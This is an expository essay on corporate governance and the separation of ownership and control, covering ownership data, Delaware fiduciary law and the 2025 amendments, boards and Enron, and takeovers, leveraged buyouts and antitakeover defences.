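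Size does not explain everything, since a study of the New York Stock Exchange in 1997 found that 49 per cent of its companies had no 5 per cent shareholder. Holderness collected his data by hand from company filings, and Cheffins and Bank accept that it may be better than the commercial databases others used. But they note that when Standard & Poor's examined its indices in 2004, most small and medium-sized companies had no family, management or corporate block above 10 per cent. They therefore offer only a limited defence of Berle and Means, which is that ownership and control never separated completely in America, but the typical very large company has lacked a dominant owner since at least the 1960s. Very large companies also make up most of the American stock market by value, with the 500 in Standard & Poor's main index accounting for about three-quarters of it.

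Even this limited claim is often false outside America and Britain. In a 1999 comparison of ownership around the world, Rafael La Porta and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 largest American companies had no shareholder with 10 per cent. Lipartito and Morii cite a worldwide average of about 36 per cent for companies with widely held shares, and much higher figures for the United States and Britain. Dispersed ownership is rarer elsewhere partly because laws against self-dealing are weak. The claim that shareholders lost control to salaried managers therefore applies mainly to the largest companies in a few countries.

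### What managers did with their freedom

A count of shareholdings can't show whether managers behaved differently once no owner was watching. George Stigler and Claire Friedland complained in 1983 that Berle and Means had left the effects of the separation "undetermined and even unstudied". Few of the economists who followed Berle and Means had found much evidence of an effect. Norman Buchanan predicted in 1940 that executives would pursue growth at the expense of profit, but saw little evidence of harm. William Baumol in 1959 and Robin Marris in 1964 built theories in which managers used their control to get salary, extra staff and pet investments. But according to Lipartito and Morii, studies found few companies that financed themselves from retained profits to escape the discipline of investors.

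One possible reason is that many managers were also substantial investors. The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy argued that a manager cares about how much of his own fortune is in the company, even if it is a tiny fraction of the company's shares. Gordon found that executives held more than $1 million of their company's stock in 46 of 116 firms, when executive pay averaged $35,000 a year. Marris added that a salaried manager might pursue profit more single-mindedly than an owner, who is entitled to run his business for satisfactions other than money.

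Other groups also limited what managers could do. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in the 1950s that unions, government and consumers had acquired enough "countervailing power" to keep large companies in check. AT&T, for example, kept its telephone rates low enough to discourage the government from intervening. But unions wanted higher wages and regulators wanted lower prices, both of which could reduce profits, so their success in limiting managers would not show that shareholders had kept control.

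Banks had more reason to side with investors, and by the 1960s they controlled large blocks of votes. A 1968 congressional report examined 49 large banks' trust departments, which manage shares for clients. In nearly a third of the 650 companies it covered, one of these banks held at least 5 per cent of the common stock. Some writers concluded that bankers now controlled American industry. Cheffins and Bank disagree, because trust departments usually supported the managers and sold their shares if results disappointed them. Banks intervened mainly as lenders, when a company was in crisis.

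The lack of evidence of harm makes it unlikely that managers plundered large companies on a grand scale between the 1940s and the 1970s. But it doesn't rule out the ordinary agency costs of extra staff and unprofitable growth, which became the main complaint against managers in the takeover era. A company that earned 8 per cent when a watchful owner would have got 10 would still have looked healthy, and nobody could have observed the missing 2 per cent directly.

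### What shareholders lost

Most of the owners who gave up control did so willingly. Between 1897 and 1903 a wave of mergers combined many family firms into national companies, and their proprietors accepted cash or shares in exchange. During the First World War, high taxes on large incomes encouraged the rich to sell shares, and middle-class investors bought them. Owners who chose to disperse their holdings may have thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. In 1985 the economists Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn also doubted that companies with dispersed owners performed any worse. But the sellers' willingness does not give the buyers any power, as Pennroad had shown.

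By the 1960s, shareholders as a group had lost the habit of choosing the board at most of the largest American companies. The legal scholar J. A. C. Hetherington wrote in 1979 that commentators generally agreed that shareholders were entirely passive in electing directors, except in special circumstances such as a proxy fight or an attempted takeover. Those exceptions show that shareholders' votes still counted.

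Investors in companies controlled through a voting trust, a pyramid or non-voting shares had lost even the power to win such a contest. Means found that about a fifth of the largest companies were controlled in these ways. Pennroad's investors had lost this power to managers, but the Van Sweringens and many others who used such devices were owners themselves. Shareholders therefore lost control in this stronger sense at only a minority of companies, and often they lost it to other shareholders. In the more common case, scattered owners could still dismiss their managers but rarely found it worth the cost.

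## Law and boards of directors

Shareholders who seldom voted still had two older protections. Courts could punish managers and controlling shareholders who took the company's money, and a board of directors could hire, supervise and dismiss the managers. These protections have become harder to separate, because Delaware judges now often ask whether independent directors approved a deal involving a conflict of interest before asking whether it was fair.

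### Why self-dealing needs a penalty

A manager who owns a fraction *s* of the company and diverts an amount *D* from it gains *D* but loses *sD* as a shareholder, for a net gain of (1 − *s*)*D*. A manager with 2 per cent of the shares who diverts $1 million gains $980,000.

The law can remove this gain by adding a penalty. Suppose that a court catches the manager with probability *p*, and then orders the manager to return the money and pay a penalty *F*. Diverting the money does not pay if

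*pF* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*D*.

If courts catch half of such thefts, the penalty for the manager with 2 per cent must exceed $980,000. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed $8.8 million. A manager who might not be caught and has no reputation to lose will not be deterred if the court can only order the money returned. Anything that makes discovery more likely reduces the penalty needed to deter theft.

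Congress passed two laws that made discovery more likely. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sell shares to the public to publish a prospectus with audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission and made listed companies keep reporting after the sale. It also made directors, officers and large shareholders disclose their own dealings in the company's shares. Berle later took some of the credit for these laws, although Ma and Shleifer know of no direct evidence that his book led to them.

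### Fiduciary duty and shareholder suits

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty. Both are fiduciary duties, which require someone to put another party's interests first in the matters entrusted to them. Delaware's courts enforce the duty of care much less strictly than the duty of loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted faithfully and do not overrule a decision just because it turned out badly. After a court held directors liable for carelessness in the 1980s, the state let companies exempt directors from such damages in their charters. The law therefore does little about low effort or ill-judged growth.

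Judges are much stricter about loyalty. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court described entire fairness, the test for conflicted deals, as the highest standard of review in corporate law. The defendants must prove that both the price and the process were fair. Such cases are hard to dismiss before trial, so even a defendant who expects to win faces heavy legal bills.

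Controlling shareholders also owe a duty of loyalty when they use their power over the company. In a 1971 case, the court allowed the Sinclair Oil Corporation to make its subsidiary pay large dividends because the minority shareholders received their proportionate share. But Sinclair had also made the subsidiary tolerate a breach of contract by another Sinclair company. Sinclair had to prove that this was fair because it benefited at the minority's expense.

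Shareholders usually enforce these duties through a derivative suit, in which one of them sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. Thomas Drew Rutledge brought the 2025 suit that led to the *Rutledge* ruling, claiming that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho, in a deal that closed at $117 million. Lawyers have more reason to sue than most shareholders do, because their fees come out of the recovery. This gets around shareholders' apathy but also encourages weak claims. Pacces (2026), in *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*, warns that lawyers may allege a breach whenever a controlling shareholder has a conflict, in the hope of a settlement.

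### Where the law is weak

*Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998), which found that most of America's largest companies had no dominant owner, covered 27 rich economies. It traced votes through chains of companies and counted a company as widely held if nobody controlled 20 per cent of its votes. In the 12 countries whose laws protected shareholders better, 48 per cent of the largest companies were widely held, compared with 27 per cent in the other 15. The difference was statistically clearer among medium-sized companies, where the figures were 38 per cent and 13 per cent.

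Families and governments controlled most of the rest. At least 69 per cent of the family-controlled companies had a family member in a top post, and three-quarters of controlling shareholders had no other large shareholder to monitor them. Ma and Shleifer quote the Belgian billionaire Albert Frère on investing in such companies: "small minority shareholder, small fool; big minority shareholder, big fool".

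La Porta and his colleagues explain the pattern by how much an owner would lose if someone else took control. Imagine a founder with 30 per cent of a company worth $100 million, in a country where whoever controls the company can divert $20 million. A founder who keeps control gets the $20 million plus 30 per cent of the remaining $80 million, or $44 million in total. If a rival takes control, the founder's shares are worth only $24 million. Where the law limits diversion to $2 million, the two figures are $31.4 million and $29.4 million, so the founder can sell shares and risk losing control without losing much money. Where the law is weak, owners keep control and outsiders pay little for small stakes, so dispersed ownership does not last.

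Other researchers have challenged the statistics. La Porta and his colleagues scored each country's laws with an "antidirector rights index". Spamann's *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010) checked the legal data and corrected the scores of 33 out of 46 countries. The corrected index no longer predicted dispersed ownership. Holderness's *Law and Ownership Reexamined* (2016) used data on individual companies in 32 countries instead of national averages and found no relation between legal protection and how concentrated ownership was. Several countries had strengthened their laws, and in most of them ownership had become more concentrated. Franks, Mayer and Rossi found in *Ownership* (2009) that shareholdings in Britain dispersed quickly through mergers before formal protection arrived in the second half of the twentieth century. They think that investors relied on informal trust.

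Some of the original researchers built a better measure. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), Shleifer, Djankov and colleagues asked law firms in 72 countries how local rules would treat one self-dealing transaction. Their index predicted a variety of stock market outcomes. But families can still control the companies in a large stock market, so this does not restore the claim about ownership. The link between weak law and self-dealing has better support. Ma and Shleifer cite studies showing that investors pay a higher premium for shares with extra votes in countries with poor protection, presumably because controlling shareholders can take more there.

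Investors can choose whom to trust, so the record that serves as the precedent makes delegation look safer than it is. Suppose that investors consider 100 companies. Forty are in places with good courts, where one controller in ten would rob them, and sixty are in places with bad courts, where six in ten would. If investors know this and buy into only the forty, delegation goes badly in 10 per cent of the recorded cases. If they had bought into all 100, it would have gone badly in 40 per cent.

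Investors did not always have protection before they bought shares. Pennroad's investors had no power over its managers, and British investors in the early twentieth century had little formal protection. But the British shareholders tended to live near the directors, so they may have had other ways to judge and shame them. American investors could already rely on courts to enforce directors' duties, although Berle and Means, who praised those courts, also called them inadequate. Corporate history therefore has fewer examples of principals who delegated first and gained protection later than the success of American companies might suggest.

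### Separating proposals from approval

A board can act before damage is done, whereas courts act only afterwards, and only if somebody sues. The board appoints the chief executive, sets executives' pay, approves large decisions and replaces the chief executive if results are disappointing. Under Delaware law, its members must be natural persons. Committees do much of the board's work. An audit committee, for example, oversees the accounts and the outside auditors.

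Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen gave the standard economic case for this arrangement in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They divided a decision into four steps. With a new factory, for example, someone proposes it, someone approves it, someone builds it, and someone checks whether it earned as much as proposed. Fama and Jensen called proposing and building "decision management", and approving and checking "decision control". An owner-manager can safely do all four, because the owner pays for mistakes. Fama and Jensen argued that where decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. They noted the same division in charities, which have no shareholders.

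The board is the top layer of decision control, so it fails if the managers dominate it. Fama and Jensen thought outside directors, who often run other organisations, would resist the managers to protect their reputations as good monitors. But a director who wants to join more boards may prefer a reputation for not causing trouble, especially when chief executives influence who is invited. Within three years of making the argument with Fama, Jensen had lost faith in boards.

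American companies nevertheless adopted the remedy on a large scale. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, reports in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950–2005* (2007) that the share of independent directors on large companies' boards rose from about 20 per cent to about 75 per cent. An independent director does not work for the company and has no significant business or family ties to its managers, and the definition became stricter over the period. Gordon links the change to the growing belief that companies should maximise shareholder value, and to stock prices becoming more informative. Outsiders know less about a company than its executives do, but they can compare its share price with its competitors'.

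### Performance and dismissal

If independent directors made companies more profitable, the effect should be visible after such a large change. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found that companies with poor results tended to add independent directors, but found no sign that the additions improved results.

Companies choose their own boards, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas avoided much of this difficulty in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where information was hard to get. The two effects could cancel out in an average like Bhagat and Black's. The results also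 suggest that a board's independence helps only if its members can understand what they are approving.

Boards sometimes dismiss chief executives after poor results. In *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988), Michael Weisbach found that departures followed bad performance more closely when outsiders dominated the board. But outright dismissal is rare, at about 2 per cent of chief executives a year according to Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). Taylor's model of how a board learns about an executive's ability matched that rate only if boards acted as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of this amount to directors' reluctance rather than to any real loss for shareholders.

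Counting only open dismissals makes boards look more passive than they are, because many failed executives officially retire. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen's *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021) estimates that between 38 and 55 per cent of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well. It also finds that boards were slow to learn how able their chief executives were. Boards, which are themselves agents of the shareholders, therefore do remove other agents, but often late. The legal right to dismiss an executive may also be of little use if employees and investors side with the executive, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

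### Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, although its board had looked sound by outward measures. Nearly all the directors came from outside management, and the audit committee's chair was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. In 2000 *Chief Executive* magazine had named the board one of the five best in America.

In its most damaging decisions, the board knowingly allowed a conflict of interest. In 1999 Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, proposed to run investment partnerships that would do business with Enron. He would negotiate against his own employer, which Enron's code of conduct prohibited without special permission. The directors gave permission, and told other senior executives to review each deal and the audit committee to check the deals once a year. The partnerships then helped Enron hide losses and debt. An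 investigation led by William Powers, a law school dean who joined the board after the scandal broke, found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

Powers and his colleagues concluded that the executives had withheld important information from the board, but also that the directors had not examined closely enough what they did know. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was harsher in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), concluding that the directors had seen many warning signs and that financial ties to the company had compromised some directors' independence.

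On paper, Enron had the separation that Fama and Jensen recommended. Fastow proposed the deals and outside directors approved them. But the directors depended on Fastow and his colleagues for the facts, and until late 2000 the share price, Gordon's independent source of information, suggested that Enron was thriving. Misleading accounts had helped push that price up. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which required fully independent audit committees, and the stock exchanges soon required most boards to have an independent majority, as Enron's already had.

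### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Courts face a similar problem when they decide how much to trust directors who approve a conflicted deal. Approval by a committee of independent directors and approval by a majority of the shareholders with no stake in the other side can each substitute for bargaining between unrelated parties. For years, a controlling shareholder who used either safeguard in a buyout of the minority only shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that using both would bring the deal under the protection of the business judgment rule. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, it required both safeguards for that protection in every deal that gives a controlling shareholder a special benefit.

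A year later the Delaware General Assembly reversed much of this by passing Senate Bill 21, formally *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). The vote was 20 to 0 in the Senate and 32 to 7 in the House.

| Issue | After *Match* (2024) | After Senate Bill 21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that avoid a fairness review, for most deals | Both | Either |
| The same, for a buyout of the minority | Both | Both |
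| Committee members who must be independent | All, in the court's view | The board must find all independent; a majority of those the court accepts must approve |
| Control with less than half the votes | Actual control, with no minimum stake | At least a third of the votes, plus managerial power |

The new law also presumes that a listed company's director is independent if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's criteria. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut this. The Council of Institutional Investors objected that exchanges generally rely on what directors volunteer in questionnaires, which may leave out conflicts of interest, in a letter to the governor quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025). Shareholders can now inspect those questionnaires, but in most cases they can demand little beyond formal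 documents such as minutes, board papers and annual accounts. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) notes that shareholders often seek company records before they sue. Narrower access therefore makes wrongdoing less likely to be discovered, and the bill doesn't raise the penalty to compensate.

*The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, an NBER summary of research by Shleifer, Djankov and their colleagues, reports that an effective way to regulate large self-dealing transactions is to combine full disclosure with approval by disinterested shareholders. Senate Bill 21, by contrast, usually lets a controlling shareholder skip that vote and rely on a committee of directors.

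Pacces defends the law as a correction. Judges cannot easily tell looting from an unusual but valuable business decision, so he thinks they should mostly check the procedure. He notes that they can still examine whether a controlling shareholder met the statute's conditions. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in February 2026, when it upheld the law against Rutledge's challenge. It held that the legislators had changed the rules for judging such claims without taking the claims away from the courts. Approval by a committee that did not know the material facts, or that was grossly negligent, would still give no protection. Enron's directors might have failed that test, but a plaintiff would first have had to find out what they had not known.

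Investors may at first have reacted unfavourably to the bill. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. When the bill became public in February 2025, the Delaware companies' shares fell by 1.4 per cent relative to the others, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Delaware companies with two classes of shares, which usually give insiders extra votes, did 2.3 per cent worse than other Delaware companies. The earlier *Match* ruling had caused little or no reaction, which suggests that investors had not found the stricter rules costly.

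*Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by the economists Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, found no effect. They compared returns over the five weeks from the bill's introduction to its signing, but only for companies in the S&P 500, and acknowledged leaving out the usual statistical controls. Few companies of that size have a controlling shareholder, so losses concentrated in controlled companies would be hard to see in the average, though they also found no effect among companies with two share classes. Khoo and Tallarita's study is more careful, and it found losses where the theory of self-dealing predicts them. But it depends heavily on one announcement date, when other news could have affected the same companies.

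Principals can rely less on the law when the people it restrains have leverage over those who write it, as they did with this bill. Managers and controlling shareholders have a large say in where a company incorporates. After a Delaware judge ruled against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, the company moved its incorporation to Texas, and Musk urged others to leave Delaware too. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the bill for the state, writes that the bill's supporters wanted to keep Delaware the leading place to incorporate and protect the fees that companies pay the state. La Porta and his colleagues had observed something similar abroad, where controlling shareholders typically lobbied against stronger rights for minority shareholders.

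The threat to leave may have been weaker than legislators feared. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* reports that few companies left Delaware after it banned bylaws that made shareholders who lost a lawsuit pay the other side's legal costs, though critics had predicted an exodus. Chekroun (2026), a professor of business law, expects Delaware to keep most public companies while Nevada and Texas attract those with controlling shareholders, in which self-dealing is the main danger.

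## Takeovers and debt

If a company's directors side with its managers, shareholders can still sell to someone who will replace both. In 1965 Henry Manne, a law professor, described this as the market for corporate control, in which buyers acquire enough shares to replace a company's managers. A takeover doesn't require a lawsuit, and small shareholders only have to accept a good price.

### How a takeover removes managers

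Manne assumed that a company's share price reflects how well its managers run it. Suppose a company would be worth 100 under good managers, but its present managers run it so badly that shareholders sell and its market value falls to 80. An outsider can buy most of the shares, elect a new board and appoint better managers, and will gain a lot if the shares can be bought at close to that value and the company recovers to 100. Worse management lowers the share price and increases the potential gain from a takeover. The risk of being replaced therefore gives managers a reason to do better even if nobody ever bids.

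A takeover also combines votes that are almost worthless one at a time. Ma and Shleifer observe that corporate votes, unlike political ones, change hands when shares do, so a buyer can collect enough of them to win. They cite 1988 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explaining why each share should carry one vote. If shareholders could sell their votes separately, they would sell them for very little, and someone who wanted control only to loot the company could buy it cheaply. When votes come attached to shares, the looter also has to pay for a claim on the profits. Takeovers could not help Pennroad's investors, who had no votes to sell.

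Share prices are not always a good guide to how well a company is managed. John Matsusaka found in 1993 that investors had welcomed most of the conglomerates assembled in the 1960s. In the 1980s, bidders made money by breaking conglomerates up. If investors had misjudged conglomerates in the 1960s, the threat of a takeover would have pushed managers to build them.

### Why small shareholders hold out

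*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that a badly run company with scattered owners will not always attract a bidder, although many economists had assumed it would. Suppose a bidder offers 90 for a company worth 80 now and 100 under better managers. Each small shareholder reasons that their holding is too small to decide whether the bid succeeds. If they keep their shares, they will have their part of 100 instead of 90 if the bid succeeds, and will have lost nothing by waiting if it fails. They therefore all hold out for 100, a price at which the bidder makes no profit on their shares, and the bid fails even though all of them would have gained from it.

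The bidder can still profit on shares bought before anyone knew about the bid. A bidder who bought 5 per cent at the old price paid 4 for a stake that will be worth 5, a gain of 1. Investigating the company, hiring lawyers and arranging the finance can easily cost more than that, in which case there is no bid and the company's value stays at 80. A bidder who already owns a fraction *t* of the shares and can raise the company's value by *G* will bid only if *tG* is greater than the cost of bidding. Here *G* is 20, so if the bid costs 3, the bidder needs more than 15 per cent of the shares before announcing it.

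*Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) therefore presents a large minority shareholder as a partial solution. An investor with 20 per cent would gain 4 from the same improvement. But when Berle and Means wrote, every shareholder of AT&T held less than 1 per cent, and so would have gained less than 0.2. The free-rider problem is thus worst at the companies whose managers have the least to fear from their own shareholders. *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) notes the further difficulty that shareholders who keep their shares pay none of the bidder's costs, and suggests that activist funds can help by brokering takeovers.

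Grossman and Hart's result depends on each shareholder being too small to affect the outcome. A pension fund whose refusal would make the bid fail cannot count on getting 100 by waiting, so it may accept less.

A bidder can also take away the reward for waiting. Grossman and Hart analysed provisions in a company's charter that exclude holdouts from part of the gain. A squeeze-out does this by letting a bidder who has bought enough shares force the remaining holders to sell. Suppose the bidder offers 85 and can squeeze out everyone else at the same price. A shareholder who waits now gets 85 instead of 100, so waiting gains nothing, and 85 is better than the current 80. A bidder who already has 5 per cent pays 80.75 for the rest. With the 4 already spent, the total is 84.75 for a company worth 100, and the gain before costs rises from 1 to 15.25. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan worked out a takeover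 mechanism to deal with free-riding and found that it closely resembled American legal practice.

The same pressure can push shareholders into a bad sale. In a two-tier offer, the bidder pays a high price for a controlling stake and a low one for the remaining shares. If the bidder buys the first 51 per cent at a price equivalent to 85 for the whole company, and the rest at a price equivalent to 60, shareholders receive about 73 for a company worth 80. They would do better if they all refused, but each hurries to sell for fear of being left with the lower price. Congress had tried to reduce such pressure with the Williams Act of 1968. According to *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025), the act requires bidders to disclose information, keep an offer open for twenty business days and accept shares from all sellers in proportion. It did not stop bidders from paying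 less in a second step, so managers who wanted takeover defences could point to a real danger to shareholders.

### The wave of the 1980s

Takeovers became a threat to the largest companies in the 1980s. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500, or 28 per cent, lost their independence during the decade. Jensen reports in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* that there were only seven deals worth more than $1 billion before 1980, and 27 in 1986 alone. He attributes part of the increase to junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower may well default. These bonds let a small bidder borrow against the assets of a much bigger target, so a company's size no longer protected its managers from a takeover.

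Of about 3,300 deals in 1986, only 40 were hostile tender offers, in which a bidder makes a public offer to shareholders against the wishes of the target's managers. Jensen warns that this count understates the pressure on managers, many of whom agreed to a deal because they feared something worse. Hostile bids also tended to succeed. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, examined all 62 hostile contests between 1984 and 1986 with a purchase price of at least $50 million. Buyers acquired 50 of the targets, and the other 12 stayed independent.

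Jensen estimates that shareholders who sold gained $346 billion from mergers and acquisitions between 1977 and 1986. Premiums in hostile offers had historically averaged more than 30 per cent over the market price, and by the mid-1980s they averaged about 50 per cent. Bidding companies' shareholders gained about 4 per cent in hostile takeovers and roughly nothing in mergers, and even those returns seemed to be declining. Jensen guessed that buyers had made at least another $50 billion, which would leave the sellers with about seven-eighths of the gains. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts such a lopsided split, although competition between bidders would also produce one.

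These figures come largely from share prices, so they measure what investors expected from the deals. They do not show that the gains came from correcting bad management, and some may have come from taxpayers or employees. Hostile targets do look somewhat like companies with an agency problem. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that their officers owned less stock than those of the average large company, and that they were less likely to be run by a member of the founding family. The opposite was true of friendly targets, which were often sold because a founder was retiring. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the evidence on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". That is hard to reconcile with Jensen's historical average gain of 8 per cent in the combined value of bidder and target, unless investors were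 systematically wrong about what would follow.

### Debt and the leveraged buyout

Takeovers are expensive, and they stop managers from wasting money only after some has been wasted. Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that debt could prevent the waste. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to return more than investors could earn elsewhere. Shareholders want this cash, but managers would rather spend it on growth, which also creates senior posts for the middle managers they have promised to promote.

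Managers can promise to pay the cash out as dividends but cut the dividends later. A promise to lenders is harder to break, because unpaid lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. Jensen proposed that companies borrow heavily and hand the money to shareholders immediately, so that future cash would have to go to the lenders.

A company might take in $100 million a year and have $40 million of worthwhile projects. If its managers put the other $60 million into ventures that return 75 cents on the dollar, shareholders lose $15 million a year. If the company then borrows $500 million at 10 per cent and gives the money to its shareholders, it pays $50 million a year in interest. The managers have only $10 million left to misuse, and the annual loss from bad ventures falls to $2.5 million. The shareholders do not need to know which ventures were bad. But if a recession cuts the company's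 income to $70 million, it can pay the interest only by giving up half of its worthwhile projects. Jensen accepted that heavy debt had such costs and thought it suited companies with plenty of cash and poor prospects for growth. Fast-growing companies already have to raise money from investors, who can then inspect their plans.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left the companies with plenty of cash just as falling consumption meant that the industry had to shrink. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion, more than a quarter of the total for the 200 companies in a leading business survey. They kept exploring even though, by estimates he cites, each dollar spent on finding and developing oil produced between 60 and 90 cents of value. They also bought businesses they knew little about,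 with Mobil going into retailing and Exxon into office equipment. Investors seem to have noticed, because oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration, whereas other industrial companies' shares rose on news of more investment. Takeovers of Gulf, Getty and Conoco produced more than $17 billion in gains for shareholders. Phillips and Unocal escaped takeover by borrowing, buying back shares and cutting their spending.

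Oil may have been an unusually clear case. Henri Servaes found in 1994 that takeover targets in general had not overspent on plant and equipment, which suggests that Jensen's explanation fits only some of the decade's deals.

The leveraged buyout put his argument into practice. A small group of investors, often together with the existing managers, borrows most of the price of a company, buys all of its public shares and uses the company's cash to repay the loans. Jensen reports that ten dollars of debt for every dollar of equity was not uncommon. Top managers often received 15 to 20 per cent of the equity. The investors who arranged the deal held most of the rest, with their own or their clients' money at risk, and controlled the board.

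In 1986 almost none of these companies had gone bankrupt, and Jensen wrote that a thorough test would require time and another recession. Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein reported in 1993 that about a third of the buyouts completed after 1985 had defaulted, though operating profits at the larger ones had still improved. Federated Department Stores went bankrupt even though it had become more valuable. Its debt and shares were worth $4.25 billion before the property developer Robert Campeau bought it in 1988, and by the time it came out of bankruptcy in 1992 it had returned about $5.85 billion in value, after adjustment for movements in the stock market. Campeau was ruined because he had paid $7.67 billion, a premium to the former shareholders that was larger than the whole gain in value.

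### How managers fought back

The most powerful defence was the poison pill, which gives every shareholder except the bidder the right to buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $80 each, and a bidder that has bought 20 of them triggers the pill. The other shareholders can now buy one new share at $40 for each share they own. If they all do, the company receives $3,200 and has 180 shares worth about $62 each. The bidder's holding falls in value from $1,600 to about $1,244, and its share of the votes from 20 per cent to 11. No sensible bidder would cross the limit, so the pill works as a deterrent without being triggered.

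Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985, and in 1990 it confirmed that a board could refuse a hostile offer. But directors can cancel a pill, so a determined bidder may ask shareholders to elect directors who will. A staggered board slows this down, because typically only a third of its members come up for election each year and the bidder has to win two annual votes to gain a majority. With both defences in place, buying shares is no longer enough, and the bidder has to win a proxy fight of the kind Rockefeller won at great expense. Shareholders can still remove the managers, so they are better placed than Pennroad's investors, but the defences make removal slower and more expensive.

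Managers also turned to state legislatures. The US Supreme Court struck down an early Illinois law in 1982, partly because it applied far beyond the state. States then wrote laws that covered only companies incorporated in the state, and the court unexpectedly upheld one in 1987. Baker counts at least 157 of these newer laws in 43 states. Some take away a large buyer's votes until the other shareholders restore them, and others require a fair price in the second step of a two-tier offer. The strictest, known as business combination laws, bar a company from merging with a large shareholder, or selling assets to one, for three to five years unless the board agreed beforehand. Bidders in the 1980s often planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the target, so a delay that long could make a bid impossible to finance.

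Companies often sought these laws to fend off a particular bidder. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) recount in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* that executives at Greyhound all but wrote Arizona's law, and that the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Legislators often passed such bills in emergency sessions. As with Delaware's 2025 amendments, the people threatened by a check on their power helped change the law it depended on.

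### What happened to shielded companies

If takeovers discipline managers, companies should change when the threat recedes. Comparing companies with and without a poison pill, a takeover defense, will not show whether they do, because managers may adopt a pill when they expect trouble. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) adds that such comparisons overlook the "shadow pill", which a board has not adopted but could adopt at any time.

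Bertrand and Mullainathan used the business combination laws instead. A company falls under the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its factories are. They could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants operated in the New York economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected. The data covered American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995, with about 224,000 annual observations of individual plants.

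After a law passed, wages at the protected companies' plants rose by about 1 per cent for production workers and about 4 per cent for white-collar workers. Managers closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so the companies did not grow. Productivity declined, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1 per cent. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers with less to fear may prefer a quiet life to building an empire. This fits poorly with Jensen's theory, which predicts that such managers will expand their companies. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller later found that profitability fell more where competition was weaker. The return on assets dropped by 1.5 percentage points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by only 0.1 in the most competitive fifth. Strong competition apparently left managers little room for slack, whether or not they faced takeovers.

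By 2018 at least 81 papers had used the state laws to study subjects ranging from innovation to the interest rates companies pay. Legal scholars objected that the laws had made very little difference. A board can adopt a poison pill in one business day, and its lawyers can keep the papers ready. Once Delaware's court had approved the device, every company incorporated there therefore had a "shadow pill", which it could use as a defense without having adopted it yet. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that this made the state laws redundant. When they corrected errors in the data and design of three influential studies, the results disappeared.

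Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accepted part of the criticism. They showed that the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed after accounting for court rulings, other state laws and the defences that companies already had. But they still found some effects, and argued that using a poison pill has drawbacks for managers, so an additional legal barrier can still matter.

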